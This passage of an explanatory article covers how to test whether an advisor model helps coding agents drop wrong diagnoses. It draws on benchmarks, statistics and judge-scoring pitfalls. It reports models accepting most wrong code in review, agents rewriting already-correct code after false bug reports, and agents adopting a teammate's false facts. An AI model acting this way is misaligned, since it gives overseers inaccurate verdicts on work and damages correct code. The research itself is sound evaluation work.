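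A useful variant of perfect advice is to tell the model only that something is wrong. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding models chains of 20 requests, with each request building on the code from the previous one. Without feedback, the models repaired 8 to 30% of newly failing tests at the next request. A single message that verification had failed raised this to 28 to 60%. An advisor that always detected when the work was wrong would therefore still leave many errors in place if it couldn't identify them.

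The developer then scores four things:

- whether the advisor challenged the framing
- whether the first model changed it
- whether the task succeeded
- in the controls, how often the first model abandoned a correct framing

How often models correct an error can differ widely from how often they complete the task. In the replays by Wang and colleagues, models usually fixed the defect behind a false claim once told of it, but most of the tasks still failed.

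The controls matter because a step that questions everything would do well on the planted errors. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that checking a question's premises poorly makes answers to general questions worse. A few tasks with nothing to fix are also worth adding. Mehta gave agents reports of bugs that he had already repaired, and the four models edited the correct code in 60 to 90% of runs.

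### What each pattern of scores points to

| Pattern | Likely fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The advisor challenges the framing much more often with the neutral briefing | The first model passes its framing on | Withhold the diagnosis or add a blind solver |
| The advisor rarely challenges it with either briefing | The advisor lacks evidence or shares the premise | See what it read, then add evidence or try another advisor |
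| The advisor challenges it, but the first model carries on | Poor uptake | Require a check before the next edit |
| The first model changes its framing, but the task fails | The first model can't do the right task either | Use a stronger first model or allow more steps |
| The first model abandons many correct framings | The advisor objects too readily, or the first model gives in too easily | Require evidence for each objection and test it |
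| The second look does as well as the consultation | The gain comes from extra work | Drop the advisor or choose one whose errors differ more |

When an advisor with tools fails to object, reading its log can help explain why. Xiao and Yu gave search agents fictional puzzles with known answers, sometimes adding a wrong hypothesis from the user, and recorded which documents the agents found and opened. The wrong hypothesis lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 points and the share of runs in which its searches turned up the evidence against the hypothesis by 41 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 found that evidence as often as before, but its accuracy still fell by 15 points. Claude Opus 5's accuracy did not fall. An advisor that misses the evidence, as Sol did, needs it in the briefing, while one that finds the evidence but still errs, as Haiku did, needs help using it.

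Reading the evidence shouldn't count as one of the scores, since it is not itself a success. Xiao and Yu also instructed agents to seek counter-evidence or read both sides, and in some cases the agents opened more counter-evidence but became less accurate.

### An example with 100 planted errors

Suppose a developer plants 100 wrong diagnoses. The first model drops 15 of them after the consultation and 12 after a second look that uses the same amount of compute. Because both conditions use the same tasks, the developer can compare the results task by task.

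| | Second look caught it | Second look missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation caught it | 7 | 8 |
| Consultation missed it | 5 | 80 |

Only the 13 tasks on which the two methods had different outcomes help to tell them apart. If the methods were equally good, each of these tasks would be a coin toss, and the chance of at least 8 heads in 13 tosses is 2,380/8,192, or 29%. The exact paired test (McNemar's test) doubles this to include an equally large lead for the second look. This gives p = 0.58, meaning that two equally good methods would differ by at least this much more than half the time.

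The result shows no benefit from the advisor, but it doesn't rule one out. An approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from 4 points worse than the second look to 10 points better. A larger sample or a larger effect would change the conclusion:

| Planted errors | Caught only by the consultation | Caught only by the second look | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 5 | 0.58 |
| 700 | 56 | 35 | 0.04 |
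| 100 | 15 | 5 | 0.04 |

The second row has the same rates and a sample seven times as large. Samples vary, though, so a developer who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size needs roughly 1,200 tasks. In the third row, the consultation catches 22 errors instead of 15, and 100 tasks are enough.

Some effects are large enough to detect in a small experiment. In *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*, Sakib and Das (2026) let the small model Phi-3 revise its answers to cybersecurity questions after reading the reasoning of a more accurate model. Phi-3 corrected 20 wrong answers and changed one right answer to a wrong one. For a split of 20 to 1, the same significance test gives p of about 0.00002.

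Running each task several times is a poor substitute for testing more tasks. In Mehta's experiment, nearly every task succeeded in all five of a model's runs or in none, so running 20 tasks five times each provides much closer to 20 independent results than to 100.

The controls need a large sample too. If the first model abandons none of 100 correct framings, its true rate of abandoning them could still be about 3%. In the earlier invented example, the first model made 60 framing errors in 1,000 tasks and got 800 tasks right. Catching 15% of the framing errors would fix at most 9 tasks, while spoiling 3% of the right answers would ruin 24.

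### Scoring mistakes

With so few catches, scoring mistakes can decide the result. If a judge wrongly counted 5% of the consultation's 85 misses as catches, it would add about four false catches, more than the consultation's lead over the second look.

*AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) has a useful rule for deciding whether a response has adopted a false fact. The benchmark gives one agent in a team a false fact and has a language model judge each later response. The judge must consider what plans, assumptions and next steps would result from following the response literally. If any substantive part depends on the false fact being true, the response has adopted it. Reporting that another agent stated the fact doesn't count, and neither does asking for verification before acting on it.

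One of their borderline cases shows why tone is a bad guide to whether an agent has adopted a false fact. The false fact was that two services communicate on port 8080. An agent asked whether traffic on that port went both ways, so that it could write its firewall rules. One annotator took the question for doubt, but the agent was planning around port 8080, so the right label was adoption. By the same rule, an advisor has adopted the rounding diagnosis if it asks whether the revenue script should round half-cents up, but not if it writes "the agent blames rounding, but check the size of the error first."

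Two people who applied the rule to 45 responses agreed on 84% of them. The four models tested, all small or older, adopted the false fact in 18 to 40% of responses on average.

*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) withdrew a published finding because of this problem. In June 2026, Rodrigues had reported that agents made more errors when each could read everything its teammates wrote, and concluded that they were spreading errors to one another. The agents were planning a trip, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong city. The judge may have counted any statement that conflicted with the facts as an error. If so, it would have marked a planner wrong for pointing out that the booking record named Lisbon but the task said Barcelona.

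Rodrigues had not kept the June outputs, so he re-scored outputs from a later version of the experiment. When he counted every mention of a wrong value, sharing messages raised the error rate by 20 points. When he counted only values that agents stated as their own, sharing lowered the rate by 2 points, which could be chance. Of 50 responses by the booking agent's teammates, 49 attributed the wrong city to someone else and one gave the right city. Language models did the labelling, and no person has checked it yet. A few other combinations of judge, wording and agent showed a small increase in asserted errors.

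The two counts can move in opposite directions. When Claude Opus 5.5 served as both the agents and the judge, sharing messages cut asserted errors from 16% to 2% of the facts scored, while the count of all mentions rose from 35% to 57%.

An advisor that challenges the rounding diagnosis has to mention rounding, so a judge in a consultation test could make the same mistake of treating a mention as an assertion. Rodrigues recommends labelling each fact as wrongly asserted, attributed to someone else, correctly asserted or absent. He also recommends including cases known to contain asserted errors, using judges from companies other than the agents' developer, and checking a sample against human labels. The first model's actions are safer evidence than its words, and a program can record whether it opened the refunds table and whether its new script subtracts refunds.

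### Test items from existing benchmarks

*XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,115 requests from people who want help with the wrong solution. In one, someone asks what to add to thicken icing that keeps sliding off their cupcakes. The cupcakes are still warm, so thicker icing won't solve the problem. The revenue agent likewise asks the advisor a sensible question about the wrong cause.

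The table gives results on the 1,557 requests from the programming site Stack Overflow. A fully pragmatic answer identifies the misconception and is mainly about solving the real problem.

| Who answered | Identified the misconception | Fully pragmatic answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 55% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47% | 25% |
| People on the site | 79% | 47% |

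Newer models have replaced most of the models tested, so the scores are more a baseline than a forecast. When models had to choose between a literal answer and one that addressed the real problem, they chose the latter 71 to 84% of the time on the Stack Overflow requests. A multiple-choice test would therefore overrate an advisor that has to come up with the right framing itself.

The real requests make better test items than the 6,272 that a model generated from how-to articles. Annotators checked 400 of the generated items and found every field correct in only 68.5%. XYBench has no files to inspect or task to finish, so it can be used only for the first score, whether the advisor challenges the framing. XYEval, the set of agent tasks with wrong suggestions described earlier, suits the other scores better because the agent can still complete each task.

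In Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark, ten newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, reviewed finished code for requests with hidden tests. They were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven of them accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong code, while the three GPT models rejected 41 to 58% of the correct code. Many of the errors in the code were broken features or omissions, so these figures don't measure framing errors alone. But they show why a test should include both correct and wrong code, since the GPT models would look like good advisors if they were tested only on wrong code.

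### When every advisor shares the premise

If every advisor model in the test accepts a wrong framing, consulting another is unlikely to help, and the agent needs a fact from a source other than a model.

The agent can run a check whose result depends on the disputed fact, such as adding up last night's exact amounts in the revenue example. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes an instruction to run this kind of check. Before changing anything, the agent predicts which inputs should fail and which should pass, runs them, and revises its hypothesis if the prediction is wrong.

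A test of whether the consultation catches framing errors fails if the test relies on the same framing. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write tests for programs with hard-to-find faults. Tests written after the faulty code found about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the task description alone found 25%. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that models wrote many more tests that treated a bug as correct behavior when they saw the buggy code than when they saw the fixed version. Models also often choose tests that can't disprove their hypotheses. In the rule-guessing games of *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), between 18% and 59% of a model's tests refuted its hypothesis.

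Telling the agent to test first is therefore not enough. When Mehta told GPT-5 to write and run a failing test before editing, it succeeded in 44.0% of runs, compared with 44.4% without the instruction. The revenue agent could easily write a failing test about half-cents. The expected value has to come from outside the agent's reasoning, as the owner's total of $17,100 does. A program that compares the script's output with that total should return both numbers, not just a failure message. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiments with two of the models, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of the message "verification failed" alone.

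An outside check can be useful even if it sometimes rejects correct work. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected one in ten correct submissions at random, the share of completed projects fell by at most 2 percentage points. Rejecting half of them removed most of the gain from checking.

The agent can also return to the primary source. For the revenue report, that is the shop's accounts, where the entries behind the $17,100 would include the refunds. Reading them would reveal the cause, whereas the check on the total only rules out rounding. Agents don't always consult the source, even when they can. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) lists, among the ways agents fail, accepting a user's imprecise description when a diagnostic tool was available. Haiku's results in Xiao and Yu's puzzles also show that finding the right document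 doesn't guarantee the right answer.

A developer can build the comparison into a tool so that it doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), a lookup returns a customer's record number only if the street the user gave matches the record. The shop's system could similarly refuse to send a report whose total differs from the accounts. This works when the program can read an independent record, so it fails if the accounts take their total from the same script.

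Sometimes only the user has the missing fact. The agent has to ask the owner if it can't open the accounts, or if it needs to decide whether a refund belongs to the day of the order or the day of the repayment. Agents seldom ask unless told to. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* cites one study in which search agents rarely asked about ambiguous requests, and another in which models often recognised an ambiguity when asked about it but otherwise answered directly. A program could require the agent to ask the user whenever the check fails and there is no other source to consult.

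The question should ask for a fact without including a diagnosis. "Shall I fix the rounding?" invites the owner to say yes, and users don't reliably correct an agent's wrong assumption. Someone who has never seen the script can answer "What do your accounts subtract from the day's orders to get $17,100?", and the answer would lead the agent to the refunds. The agent must still act on that answer. When Yerukola and colleagues told models the user's real goal, the models focused on the real problem up to twice as often, but most still did so less often than people who had seen only the original request.
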